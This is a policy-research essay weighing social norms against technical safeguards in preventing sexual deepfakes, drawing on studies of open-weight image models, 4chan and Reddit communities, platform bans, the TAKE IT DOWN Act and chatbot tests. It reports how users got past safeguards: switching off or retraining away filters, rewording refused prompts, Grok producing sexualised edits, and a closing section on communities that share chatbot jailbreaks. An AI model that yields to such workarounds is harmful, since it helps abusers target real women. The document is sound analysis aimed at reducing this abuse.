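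There is better evidence that some people believe a fake does little harm. Adults treat fakes as somewhat less serious than real images, and the respondents who accepted a fake video of themselves most often said it wouldn't harm them, though they were usually talking about sports videos. Perpetrators tended to agree that sexual deepfakes can be harmful but made an exception for their own. One said he could see how such an image might compromise some people, but in his case "it was fine. It was quite funny".

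A campaign about the general harm of deepfakes may therefore repeat what such people already believe, so it would have to challenge the exception. The lack of consequences probably makes the exception easier to believe. None of the ten had faced legal penalties, and the three victims who tried to report their cases to the police got no useful help.

Survey answers are a poor guide to what people will do. Many visitors to the littered garage dropped their handbills, though nearly everyone disapproves of littering. A survey respondent considers an imaginary case alone and at leisure, while someone in a group chat has a particular photograph, an app and friends waiting to laugh. Survey answers can also overstate how many people would make a deepfake, since far more people tolerate the mildest scenarios than ever make one.

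Answers also depend on who is asking. One of the three creators Mink and colleagues interviewed talked freely about making sexual deepfakes until the interviewer asked about personal boundaries, then denied having made any sexual content. That creator evidently knew the researcher would disapprove, but had made the images anyway.

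## How much misuse do safeguards prevent when the culture stays the same?

Some people make sexual deepfakes even though they know that others would disapprove. Safeguards work whether or not anybody approves of them, so they could in principle stop these people too. Nobody has measured how many they would stop by giving the same users stronger and weaker safeguards, but companies have released similar tools with very different protections to much the same public. Kamachee and colleagues use those releases to argue for safeguards.

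### Two image generators from 2022

In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, one of the first image generators that could reliably turn a short description into a nearly photographic image. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers, filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked requests for explicit content or named celebrities, checked the finished images and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make sexual deepfakes on a large scale.

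Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model. It came with a filter that users could switch off and licence terms that the company couldn't enforce. Stability AI had trained it on a huge collection of web images that included pornography and child sexual abuse material. The first abusers mostly targeted celebrities. By September, new software let people train the model to reproduce a person's face from three to five photographs, and within months communities had formed around making sexual deepfakes.

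Attitudes to women can hardly have changed between April and August, so they don't explain why Stable Diffusion became a standard means of abuse and DALL-E 2 didn't. But Stable Diffusion was also free, private and easy to adapt, and any of these might have attracted abusers even if DALL-E 2 had had no filters. Outsiders also can't see what people asked DALL-E 2 for, or what its filters missed. OpenAI's overall approach clearly worked much better than Stability AI's, but we can't tell from this comparison which part of it mattered most.

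### The version that was bad at nudes

Stability AI then came closer to an experiment. It removed adult images from the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, in November 2022. It appears to have put them back for the next major version, SDXL, in July 2023, but published no details. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, a website where people share altered models and add-ons, for variants of each version that users had tagged as sexual. They also report the ratio of sexual to other variants, which is enough to work out the last two columns of the table.

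| Version | Adult images in training data | Sexual variants | Other variants | Sexual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 37,075 | About 75,700 | 33% |
| 2 | Removed | 186 | About 930 | 17% |
| SDXL | Apparently yes | 19,015 | About 27,600 | 41% |

Version 2 had over 99% fewer sexual variants than version 1, but it also had nearly 99% fewer variants of other kinds, because people had largely stopped building on it. If the ratio of sexual to other variants had stayed the same, version 2 would have had about 456 sexual variants instead of 186. On the most cautious reading, then, the filter itself cut their number by about 60%.

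The real effect on version 2 was probably larger, since one Reddit user said people had abandoned it because it couldn't make sexual images. Another complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists, which a filter for adult content doesn't obviously explain. Searches for sexual images on Civitai gave a similar result, with 128 hits for version 2 and at least 179,345 for version 1. These counts don't separate deepfakes from pictures of invented people, and Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model popular for one is popular for the other.

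A bigger problem is that anyone who disliked the filtered model could keep using the unfiltered version 1, so total abuse may hardly have fallen. The same filter would probably have prevented much more abuse if Stability AI had applied it to version 1, before abusers had a good alternative.

Training data can limit abuse regardless of what an app's users want. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* describes DeepNude, a 2019 undressing app that couldn't produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women.

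### Which models abusers choose

Abusers mostly use open-weight models, at least where researchers have looked. On 4chan's adult board, *From Celebrities to Anyone* attributes 42.4% of wholly AI-generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux, another open-weight family. It attributes 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 7.3% to the next most common model. These figures are approximate because a commercial detector inferred the model from the finished file. They exclude photographs in which someone had replaced only the clothes, because the detector couldn't reliably identify the model used for those edits.

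Kamachee and colleagues found a similar concentration in sexual video generally. Among ten popular families of open-weight video models, Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for 86% of search hits in three sexual forums on Reddit. On Civitai, Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos but also 91% of the other videos, so the 94% mostly reflects Wan's general popularity.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* reports only a few cases in which people on the board had misused restricted commercial tools. This fits the idea that the restrictions work, since abusers would have less reason to install and adapt a model themselves if commercial safeguards did nothing. But abusers might also prefer open models because nobody can watch what they do with them.

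Grok helps separate these explanations because it is a commercial product with weak safeguards. In the 4chan discussion that Medeiros and colleagues studied, Grok accounted for 12.9% of model mentions and Stable Diffusion for 11.7%. The data end in November 2025, before the surge of public edits on X. So people in a community that prized running its own models were still interested in a company's product with weak safeguards. A mention doesn't prove use, though, and some comments may have been complaints about refusals.

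Alibaba's Wan model is a difficult case for advocates of filtering. Alibaba says it filtered inappropriate content out of the training data, but it describes the filtering in only one sentence and didn't answer questions from Kamachee and colleagues. The filter may have been weak, or users may have retrained the model on the kind of content the filter removed. None of the ten developers reported suppressing sexual content after training, and none reported testing what its model could do once users had retrained it.

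Open video models have mostly had weak safeguards, so their record doesn't show how well strong ones would hold. Kamachee and colleagues cite an experiment in which an image model resisted up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images and could still learn from harmless ones. That is encouraging, but a determined community could keep retraining a model for longer than the experiment did.

Nudify apps are a large gap in this evidence. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a 2026 investigation of apps in Google's and Apple's stores that could digitally undress women or put them in bikinis. People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times, though presumably often for other purposes. Nobody has established which models nudify apps use. If some of the apps use large companies' commercial models, the 4chan figures make those companies' safeguards look better than they are.

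### Requests that nobody answers

Most people who ask for deepfakes on 4chan don't visibly receive them, even though the community there approves of deepfakes. Two studies measured how often these requests succeed and found very different rates.

| | Medeiros and colleagues | *From Celebrities to Anyone* |
|---|---|---|
| Where | One recurring discussion on a general board | The adult request board |
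| Requests for images | 17,702 | 16,876 |
| What counted as success | A direct reply with media or a resource | A sexual deepfake of the same person anywhere in the thread |
| Successes | 62 (0.4%) | 3,814 (22.6%) |

The first measure misses any provider who posts the image without replying to the request. It may also be unreliable. Medeiros and colleagues write that in most months about three out of 100 to 200 requests succeeded, or 1.5% to 3%, but they don't explain how this fits with 62 out of 17,702.

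The second measure is much looser. If someone asks for an actress and the thread already contains a fake of her, the request counts as successful even if nobody responded to it. The measured rate can also be too low, because the face-matching software sometimes failed when a face was unclear. The researchers think the true rate is higher than 22.6%. Both studies miss images that providers sent privately. Some of the difference between the two boards may also be real, since one exists for requests and the other is mainly for people who make their own images.

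Even by the looser measure, 13,062 requests in 41 days had no visible result, or about 320 a day. These people had encouragement but lacked the skill, the equipment or a willing provider, which is good evidence that a favourable norm isn't enough to produce an image. Safeguards are probably one reason they lacked the means, because fewer people would need to ask a stranger for a fake nude if every mainstream chatbot would make one.

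But 320 unanswered requests a day doesn't mean 320 deepfakes prevented, because one person can post the same photograph many times, and someone the board ignores can go elsewhere. *From Celebrities to Anyone* cites research that found nudify apps charging as little as $0.06 per image, so few requesters can have been unable to get a deepfake. Either many of them went on to use an app, or a few cents and a little trouble were enough to deter them. The second would be strong evidence that modest obstacles work, but nobody has followed requesters to find out which happened.

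Some people may also learn to make the images themselves. Medeiros and colleagues found that 983 of 26,523 requests succeeded. Excluding requests for images, 921 of 8,821 succeeded, or about 10%. By these figures, the community fulfilled requests for tools or information far more often than requests for finished pictures. Three-quarters of the requests for resources were for tools that people could use to generate images themselves. A safeguard that sends people to such a community may stop most of them for now but turn a few into skilled abusers.

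### Is an obstacle worth having if people can get past it?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that new safeguards can still help when capable models are already on thousands of private computers. They use research on piracy to answer the common objection that one more careful company changes nothing, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. Pirated films never disappeared, but when links to pirated material were removed from search results, casual pirates bought copies while determined ones kept looking. One study they cite concluded that removing the links raised legal sales by 11–14%.

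The comparison with piracy is helpful but imperfect, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy the same film, while a fake nude of a classmate has no legitimate version. It probably fits people who are merely curious better than people with a particular target. Kamachee and colleagues add that many offenders are teenagers without technical skills.

### The same requests to different products

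Journalists have run simpler tests than these by giving several commercial products the same requests. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the results of a test Reuters ran after X's restrictions of January 2026. Reuters also gave identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused to produce any images.

Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round of tests and for 29 of 43 (67%) in the second, five days later, according to Malwarebytes. With so few requests, the drop could be chance. In 31 of the 45 first-round cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person in the photograph was vulnerable or would feel humiliated. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity, so the results don't cover the most explicit requests.

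The same people made the requests to Grok and its rivals, so users' norms can't explain why the chatbots responded differently. Three competitors refused the requests and still had popular chatbots, which rebuts a possible defence of xAI, that no company could have prevented this kind of abuse without crippling its product.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that in a June test by Wired magazine, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked prompts that had worked on Grok, while Gemini refused one and complied with another. Claude's refusal is weak evidence about image safeguards because Claude doesn't generate images. A refusal in a brief test also doesn't mean a product is safe from persistent users. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites an earlier Wired report that people had used both ChatGPT and Gemini to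 put women in bikinis.

A company may also guard against one kind of harm and neglect another. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated tests from the spring on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company. They ran the new tests in October, when the approaching American midterm elections gave the companies an obvious reason to be careful. Some companies may not adopt a good safeguard even years after it becomes available.

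### How communities weaken safeguards

Those who emphasise norms can reply that communities share out the work of defeating a safeguard, so most members need only follow a guide.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found 23,947 image models, across eight websites, whose creators advertised them for purposes that at least one of the sites prohibits or restricts. About 95% were small add-ons. When the researchers could identify how a model was made, it was nearly always by retraining an existing one. Only 45 of the 1,141 full models included the standard filter for harmful images, and eight of those came with instructions for disabling it. Some models remained available elsewhere after a site had removed them.

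These numbers need careful reading because the study counted copies and different versions separately, and its definition of harm includes ordinary pornography and copyrighted cartoon characters. It labelled only 935 models as imitating real people, though someone could combine a general sexual model with an add-on for a particular face. It is also unsurprising that few of the models had filters, since the collection consists of models that people advertise for breaking the rules.

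The community did the retraining, but it depended heavily on what Stability AI had released. Of the models that named what they were built on, 79% belonged to three families that all go back to that company's releases. One is the early Stable Diffusion versions, and the other two, Illustrious and Pony, descend from SDXL. More than half of these models go back to SDXL, the version for which Stability AI apparently stopped filtering out adult images.

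It isn't clear how much the retraining adds. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the altered models and had an AI model rate the outputs from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The average was 3.42 for requests that matched a model's advertised purpose, compared with 3.07 for the unaltered models. The increase is modest, and the two averages cover different mixes of requests.

In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) made a fairer comparison by giving five open-weight models the same sexual requests and asking people to judge the images. SDXL produced sexually explicit images in 32% of cases, and a version altered by a community did so in 50%. With only 50 images from each model, this difference could be due to chance. FLUX.1-dev, a standard model from another developer, reached 66% with no community changes. The gap between the two developers'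 models was nearly twice that between SDXL and its altered version.

Add-ons make the most difference to how well a model imitates a particular woman, which neither test measures. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that SDXL made 36.4% of the celebrity images but only 18.2% of the images of private people, probably because members had already made and shared so many add-ons for celebrities, which removed most of the remaining work.

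Users can also influence the developer directly. Kamachee and colleagues report that Stability AI appears to have resumed training on sexual images after users complained about version 2. If the complaints were the reason, a norm among users led the company to drop its own filter, and nobody had to bypass it. The company could still have refused, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2.

The reply therefore refutes the view that a safeguard's strength is fixed on the day of release, and developers should test open-weight models with organised users in mind. But the reply doesn't show that safeguards are futile, because retraining takes work, most people who ask for images don't do it themselves, and those who do depend on a few companies for the models they start from. The argument is also much weaker for hosted products, because a community can share tips about them but can't alter them, and the company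 can respond.

### Harm that a filter doesn't recognise

Hosted products have a different weakness, because a filter that checks each request separately can allow a series of small edits that it would have blocked as a single large one. The edits may come from different people, as when strangers on X each requested another version of a teenager's photograph.

A Guardian test in October 2026 shows that some products' safeguards cover only a narrow range of harm. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026), chatbots removed religious head coverings from simulated portraits but refused some requests to remove dresses. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok both removed a woman's hijab but refused to remove a dress, while Gemini refused the hijab request until the reporter reworded it. ChatGPT said that removing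 a dress would expose the body. After refusing, Grok offered a "less explicit version" of the edit, which might have left the woman in underwear.

The test hurt nobody because the woman in the picture was AI-generated. A single reporter's attempts can't establish how often each product would comply, but they suggest that the filters mainly detect exposed skin. For a woman who wears a hijab, a picture of her without it may be a serious violation, and a man who wants to humiliate her in front of her family would know that.

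Developers can fix part of this without changing anyone's norms. They can compare the latest picture with the original photograph instead of the previous edit, and a platform such as X can count how many people are altering the same woman's pictures. Requests to remove a hijab are harder to handle, because the woman herself might make the same request to see how she looks without it. The two cases differ in whether she gave permission, which a model can't detect. The setting that the attorneys general demanded from xAI would help only when the photograph comes from her own posts on X.

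## What happens when a community is banned, a model library cleans up or a law passes?

Companies and governments can also close forums where people share abusive images and tools, delete the models that people exchange or make it a crime to publish the images. Users may then give up or go elsewhere, and researchers were studying which they do before deepfakes appeared.

### Bans before image generators

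Reddit closed several hateful forums in 2015, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) measured hate speech to judge whether the closures had worked. In its review of earlier research, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) lists the 2017 study among those where a ban reduced activity and toxicity on the platform that imposed it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied two other Reddit groups, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that moved to their own websites. The review lists this study among those where communities moved, split up or drifted to places with weaker moderation.

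Both results can be right, because a platform can remove a group without changing how its members behave. Pushing people who post hateful content onto a smaller site may still help, since fewer people will see their posts there. It helps less with a fake nude of a classmate, which someone can make on any site and send to her friends.

Laws can also displace activity. In 2018 the US Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking, and two large sex-advertising sites closed within two weeks. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased on sites outside US jurisdiction. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research that found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women.

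### From r/deepfakes to MrDeepFakes

The first deepfake community, r/deepfakes, lasted about two months before Reddit banned it in February 2018. The site MrDeepFakes opened eight days later. Timmerman and colleagues found that its forum averaged 724.5 posts a month from 2020 to August 2021, about 9.5% of the number on r/deepfakes in its busiest month.

That comparison overstates the ban's success. The busiest month was January 2018, when press coverage was attracting curious people, and the forum was only one part of MrDeepFakes, which mainly hosted videos. Still, some people probably did give up. In August 2018 one member complained that after bans by Reddit, Twitter, Discord and others, the community had "lost a lot of its members".

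The ban also affected the people who stayed. About half the threads on r/deepfakes had asked for or offered technical help, and Reddit removed these along with the pornography. The help and the pornography then reappeared together on MrDeepFakes. Learners had few other options, as Stack Overflow had only 15 questions about the leading deepfake program, six of them answered. Timmerman and colleagues call this a cautionary tale about banning a whole community while its technology is still developing.

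Members also came to expect more bans. Some joined a Discord group for deepfakes, but one of them predicted that "we'll get banned eventually". Many saw MrDeepFakes as the only safe place left. Members advised each other to encrypt their files and use false names. When an internet provider blocked the site, they used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach it. The ban seems to have left a smaller, more secretive community that was harder to disrupt.

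### A law and a closure, one week apart

By 2023, 48 American states had laws against sharing intimate images without consent, but Congress had repeatedly failed to pass a national one. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish such images, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. It doesn't punish people who ask for deepfakes or teach others to make them. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, and it became law on 19 May.

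MrDeepFakes closed on 4 or 5 May, depending on the account. Its notice said that a "critical service provider terminated service permanently". The timing suggests that the provider was reacting to the Act, but nobody has confirmed this.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as one event and looked for its effects on three other sites. Two of them, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them, mainly host pornography. The third was 4chan's board for adult requests. They counted weekly activity from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the vote.

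The researchers used a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened without the vote, because a simple before-and-after count would be misleading if the whole site was growing. They searched for a weighted mix of the site's other sections, such as those for ordinary kinds of pornography, that had closely tracked the deepfake section before the vote. They assumed that without the vote, the deepfake section would have kept following that mix.

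Suppose the best mix was 60% of one section and 40% of another. If those sections had 1,500 and 1,000 posts in a later week, the estimate for the deepfake section would be

0.6 × 1,500 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 1,300 posts.

If it actually had 2,000, the gap would be +700. The table shows the average weekly gaps that the researchers found.

| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
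|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +102.7 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17.0 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −64.8 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
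| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The ranks come from a placebo test. The researchers treated each of the other sections as if the vote had affected it instead, and measured how much worse its synthetic control fitted afterwards than before. If the deepfake section has the largest change of the 27 sections, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037, which is roughly how often a section picked at random would come first.

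Relative to each section's average activity over the study, the increase in posts was about half on Website A, a third on 4chan and just over a tenth in Website B's AI section. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mostly moved deepfake activity to other sites.

### Did the law and the closure cause the rise?

On Website A, the rise started too early to be explained by the House vote or the closure of MrDeepFakes. Posts in the deepfake section began to exceed the estimate in mid-March and were clearly above it by mid-April, before either event. When the researchers moved the starting date back to 16 March, the average gap hardly changed, but the contrast between the fit before and after that date became about eight times as strong.

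There are two proposed explanations for the rise. Users may have anticipated the American law, or they may have been reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required many websites to assess their risks by 16 March. Neither can be ruled out, but people leaving MrDeepFakes after it closed can't have started the rise.

A third possibility is that AI-made pornography was growing faster than other kinds. Activity in Website A's deepfake section was below its estimate in late 2024, and activity on 4chan's request board was below its estimate before the vote. Both then rose above their estimates. If a better or cheaper image tool had spread that spring, it would have increased activity in these sections but not in the comparison sections. A synthetic control made from ordinary pornography can't distinguish such growth from displacement.

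The Act also covers real intimate images, so it could have discouraged some posts in the comparison sections, which would exaggerate the gap.

The results from Website B fit a general AI boom better than displacement. The site's "AI-generated" tag covers anything made with AI, including pictures of people who don't exist. The tags for fakes and celebrities are more likely to mark images of real people, and neither showed a significant change. The researchers acknowledge that users might have stopped using those two tags to avoid attention, but in that case the site's figures are weak evidence about deepfakes either way.

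4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the vote. A backlog of requests could explain a busy week or two, but not a gap averaged over 23 weeks. The outage might have had a lasting effect if people returned to some boards more than others. The statistical evidence is also weakest here. With only ten boards to compare, the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. The researchers count this as significant because no lower value was attainable, although it does not meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

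Most of the extra posts on 4chan were probably not deepfakes. In a sample of 1,000 posts that opened threads, 86.1% asked for a deepfake, but most requests on that board get no visible answer. Most targets were private people, described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates. MrDeepFakes officially banned such targets, so its former members are not the obvious source of these requests.

MrDeepFakes also had too few contributors to explain the growth. Earlier research had counted 1,880 over the site's history, while Website A alone gained about 2,600 more newly active contributors than expected in 23 weeks, although someone who returned after a two-month break could be counted more than once. Some of the newcomers may have only watched videos on MrDeepFakes before, but much of the growth is probably unrelated to that site.

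Finally, the vote and the closure happened too close together for anyone to separate their effects. A closure pushes people onto other sites, while a law may deter them from posting. If the law had prevented 300 posts a week on a site and the closure had added 1,000, the researchers would have seen only a rise of 700. Their conclusion that users knew about the law but weren't deterred is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

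The study makes it unlikely that the two events together caused a large, lasting fall on these sites. It can't show whether enforcing the Act works, because platforms had no duty to remove anything until May 2026.

### How users reacted to the law

Posts from 4chan suggest that some users adapted to the Act. Medeiros and colleagues quote one who said they "share in Session groups since that isn't technically covered in the law". Session is an encrypted messaging app that doesn't ask for users' identities. Another user reserved "more extreme" images for Session. In September 2025 someone wrote that a well-known maker of add-ons "only shares them via torrent because he is American". A torrent passes files directly between users' computers.

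These people kept sharing, but in a different way. The change may still reduce harm a little, because a newcomer is less likely to stumble on a private group than on a public thread. But it also makes the worst material harder for victims and the police to find.

Others saw little risk. A user who asked in October 2025 whether anyone had been arrested under the new law was told that no one had, and that celebrity deepfakes appeared every day on many platforms. A law that people know about but never see enforced may even strengthen the descriptive norm, since every new post suggests that others aren't worried.

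### When a model library cleans up

In April 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image models, announced policy changes, which Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro link to expected scrutiny. In May it removed models designed to reproduce real people, and it paused card payments after a payment company withdrew.

Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of models, add-ons and similar resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August. They suggest that Civitai's former users may have moved their sharing there. This is possible, but the data begin on 9 June, after the removal, so the normal level before it is unknown. The delay of about two months and the quick return to lower levels also make the cause hard to identify.

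In July, one user wrote that since Civitai's ban "we had to make private new ones", but that add-ons for two celebrities could not be found. The community was replacing the add-ons it had lost, but slowly and incompletely. Anyone who wanted a fake of either woman would now have to train an add-on, persuade someone else to train one or use another method.

Copies of deleted models can also remain available. *From Celebrities to Anyone* identified 1,451 models shared on 4chan that their publishers described as sexual, and nearly all the links led to one public archive. Of the models shared through that archive, 63.0% had been deleted at least once from the site that first hosted them, usually Civitai or Hugging Face, but people could still download them.

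The survival rate of deleted models could be much lower than 63%. The archive exists to preserve deleted models, and the researchers counted only working links, so their data left out any model that had disappeared completely. But someone who finds the archive can recover many deleted models at once, which supports the paper's advice to stop harmful models before publication. The other 37% had apparently never been deleted, so the original hosts still had models to remove.

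Nudify apps are even easier to replace. Medeiros and colleagues found a Reddit user asking what had happened to an app that had disappeared from the messaging service Telegram. One reply lamented unused credits, and another recommended an alternative with a referral link. Such links typically earn the person who posts them free credits, so people may have a financial reason to suggest another app to users who lose one.

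### Since platforms had to remove images

The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, says platforms must now offer a way to report intimate images published without consent, and must delete them and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The limit to identical copies matters with AI because an abuser can generate a new picture of the same woman instead of reposting the old one.

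The day after the duty began, the FTC warned 12 nudify services that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal, and that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. A service could resolve that complaint by adding a request form and still sell fake nudes. The FTC had also written to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit and X. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invited victims to report platforms that miss the deadline.

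The duty to remove images on request works better for some sites than others. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, Website B generally seems to comply with removal requests, while Website A appears to ignore them and has used several domain names and changed technical providers. 4chan explains how to request a removal, but posts there usually disappear within days, often before anyone could act, and other users may have saved the image by then.

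Prosecutors have more direct powers. In June 2026 American authorities seized the domains CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, the first such seizure under the Act. The Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes hundreds of thousands of deepfakes, which visitors could browse by tags such as "rape" and "degradation". Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France, where police arrested a man in Nice. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that French investigators counted 14,000 people depicted and 200,000 user accounts.

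A site's operator who loses a web address can register another, but an arrest is much harder to recover from. Researchers could repeat the synthetic-control study for the weeks around this seizure. It might be a better test than the MrDeepFakes case because Congress wasn't passing a new law at the same time. But the removal duty had begun only three weeks earlier, so researchers would still have to separate its effect from that of the seizure.

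By July, federal prosecutors had cited the Act in a string of cases, some of which raised serious questions, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). The answer the 4chan user was given, that nobody had been arrested, is now out of date. If fear of prosecution deters people, the effect should be easier to find in data from 2026 than from the summer of 2025.

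Some states want to ban the tools themselves. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, thinks people should shun both nudify apps and Grok, but agrees with xAI that the law is far too broad. He argues that a badly drafted law doesn't help norms form. He is probably right that a defeat in court would send the wrong message, though a narrower law might survive and still express disapproval.

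### Did the norms survive, or did the alternatives?

People who carry on after losing a site may do so because the group's norms survived, because they found another site that allows it, or both. If the norms matter more, closing sites will keep failing until members' expectations change. If the availability of other sites matters more, closing or restricting enough of them could work even if nobody's attitudes improve.

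The move from Reddit to MrDeepFakes is the best evidence that a community's norms can survive a ban. Members had no comparable site to join, and within a few years they rebuilt the same mixture of technical help, requests and pornography. The 4chan users also made their own replacements for Civitai's add-ons. People with no attachment to the group would have had less reason to make add-ons for others.

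The three sites in Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study fit the second explanation better. All of them existed before MrDeepFakes closed, so nobody had to organise anything. Relative to site size, activity grew most on Website A, which ignores removal requests, and least on Website B, which generally honours them. With only three sites, this could easily be coincidence, but we would expect this pattern if people choose the least restrictive site.

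Closing a site may also weaken norms directly. Members of a forum constantly see what others do and admire, which maintains the expectations behind its norms. People who lose the forum and don't find another no longer get those reminders. Counts of posts on the surviving sites don't include these people, so displacement looks more complete than it is.

Researchers could learn more by following individuals. If former members of MrDeepFakes still targeted only celebrities on sites that allow fakes of anyone, that would suggest they had adopted the site's celebrity-only rule as their own norm. If they started asking for fakes of coworkers, that would suggest the rule had restrained them only while someone enforced it. This is very hard to check on 4chan, where users are anonymous, but Website A has usernames, so a researcher could look for names from MrDeepFakes among its new contributors.

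## Does the same pattern hold for hateful images, jailbreak sharing, fraud and weapons?

Sexual deepfakes may be an unusually good case for the claim that norms drive misuse. People have made them in forums for years, and newcomers find teachers, admirers and ready-made excuses there, but someone who runs a scam or plans a terrorist attack may not need any of that.

### Propaganda "for fun"

In October 2023, 4chan users began mass-producing racist pictures with Bing Image Creator, a free Microsoft tool that ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Microsoft had opened the new version to everyone on 3 October, and by 5 October journalists were reporting an organised campaign, according to Media Matters, an American group that monitors right-wing media. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) describes pictures of Orthodox Jewish men preparing to eat a baby, carrying migrants across the US border or committing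 the 9/11 attacks.

The organisers linked to a visual guide and invited others to help. 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images* quotes the invitation: "We're making propaganda for fun. Join us, it's comfy". Someone could join for the jokes and the company without caring much about the cause. Media Matters found hundreds of posts that linked to Bing's generator and together drew more than 100,000 replies. Many replies contained a picture that looked AI-made, but the total also includes ordinary chat, so it isn't a count of hateful images.

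The audience supplied ideas and instructions and spread the images. Many participants were needed because the aim was to flood the internet. Antisemitic caricatures are centuries old, and one more has little effect unless many people share it, so a campaign like this weakens as participants lose interest.

Microsoft responded by blocking some prompts and improving its safeguards, according to the OECD's *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023). Without counts from before and after, we can't tell how many pictures these changes prevented. Hateful images are probably harder to filter than nudes, since the insult often depends on what viewers already associate with the people shown.

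### Mocking the dead on Sora

Fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. spread in October 2025, apparently without an organised campaign. OpenAI had just launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, and people downloaded it a million times in under five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025). Michigan Public (2025) reports that realistic videos of him stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and acting out racial stereotypes "rocketed across social media". Some people sent AI videos of King to his daughter, Bernice King, who publicly asked them to stop.

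On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would no longer depict him. OpenAI had seen "strong free speech interests" in showing historical figures but now said that families should have the final say. Users had also made videos of Robin Williams and Stephen Hawking. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025) reports that other estates could also ask the company to block a likeness. This gave some protection to the dead, who couldn't use the consent settings that Sora offered living people. But an estate first had to learn of the fakes and complain, by which time many people might have seen them.

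Bernice King appealed to a norm that most people surely hold, that one shouldn't taunt someone with videos of a dead parent. We don't know how many people listened to her. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025) describes a fake of Martin Luther King Jr. swearing that somebody posted directly beneath OpenAI's statement. The person may have made it before the block, so it doesn't prove that the block failed, but it does suggest that some users treat a public ban as another chance to get a laugh.

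### Groups that share jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to do something its developer trained it to refuse. When one person finds a jailbreak and shares it, thousands of others can use it to weaken the same safeguard, including people who never join the group that shared it.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, the chat service Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, shared by 803 accounts. Most of these accounts (632, or 78.7%) shared a jailbreak only once. Only 28 shared them over more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. Those 28 accounts therefore shared about 250 prompts, or 18% of the jailbreaks, which is close to the 21% of deepfakes on 4chan's adult board that its 61 active providers posted.

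Most members of these groups seem to have read jailbreaks without posting any. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, and the researchers found jailbreaks from only 183 accounts there, or 1.4%. The true percentage may be a little higher because their software looked for prompts in a standard format.

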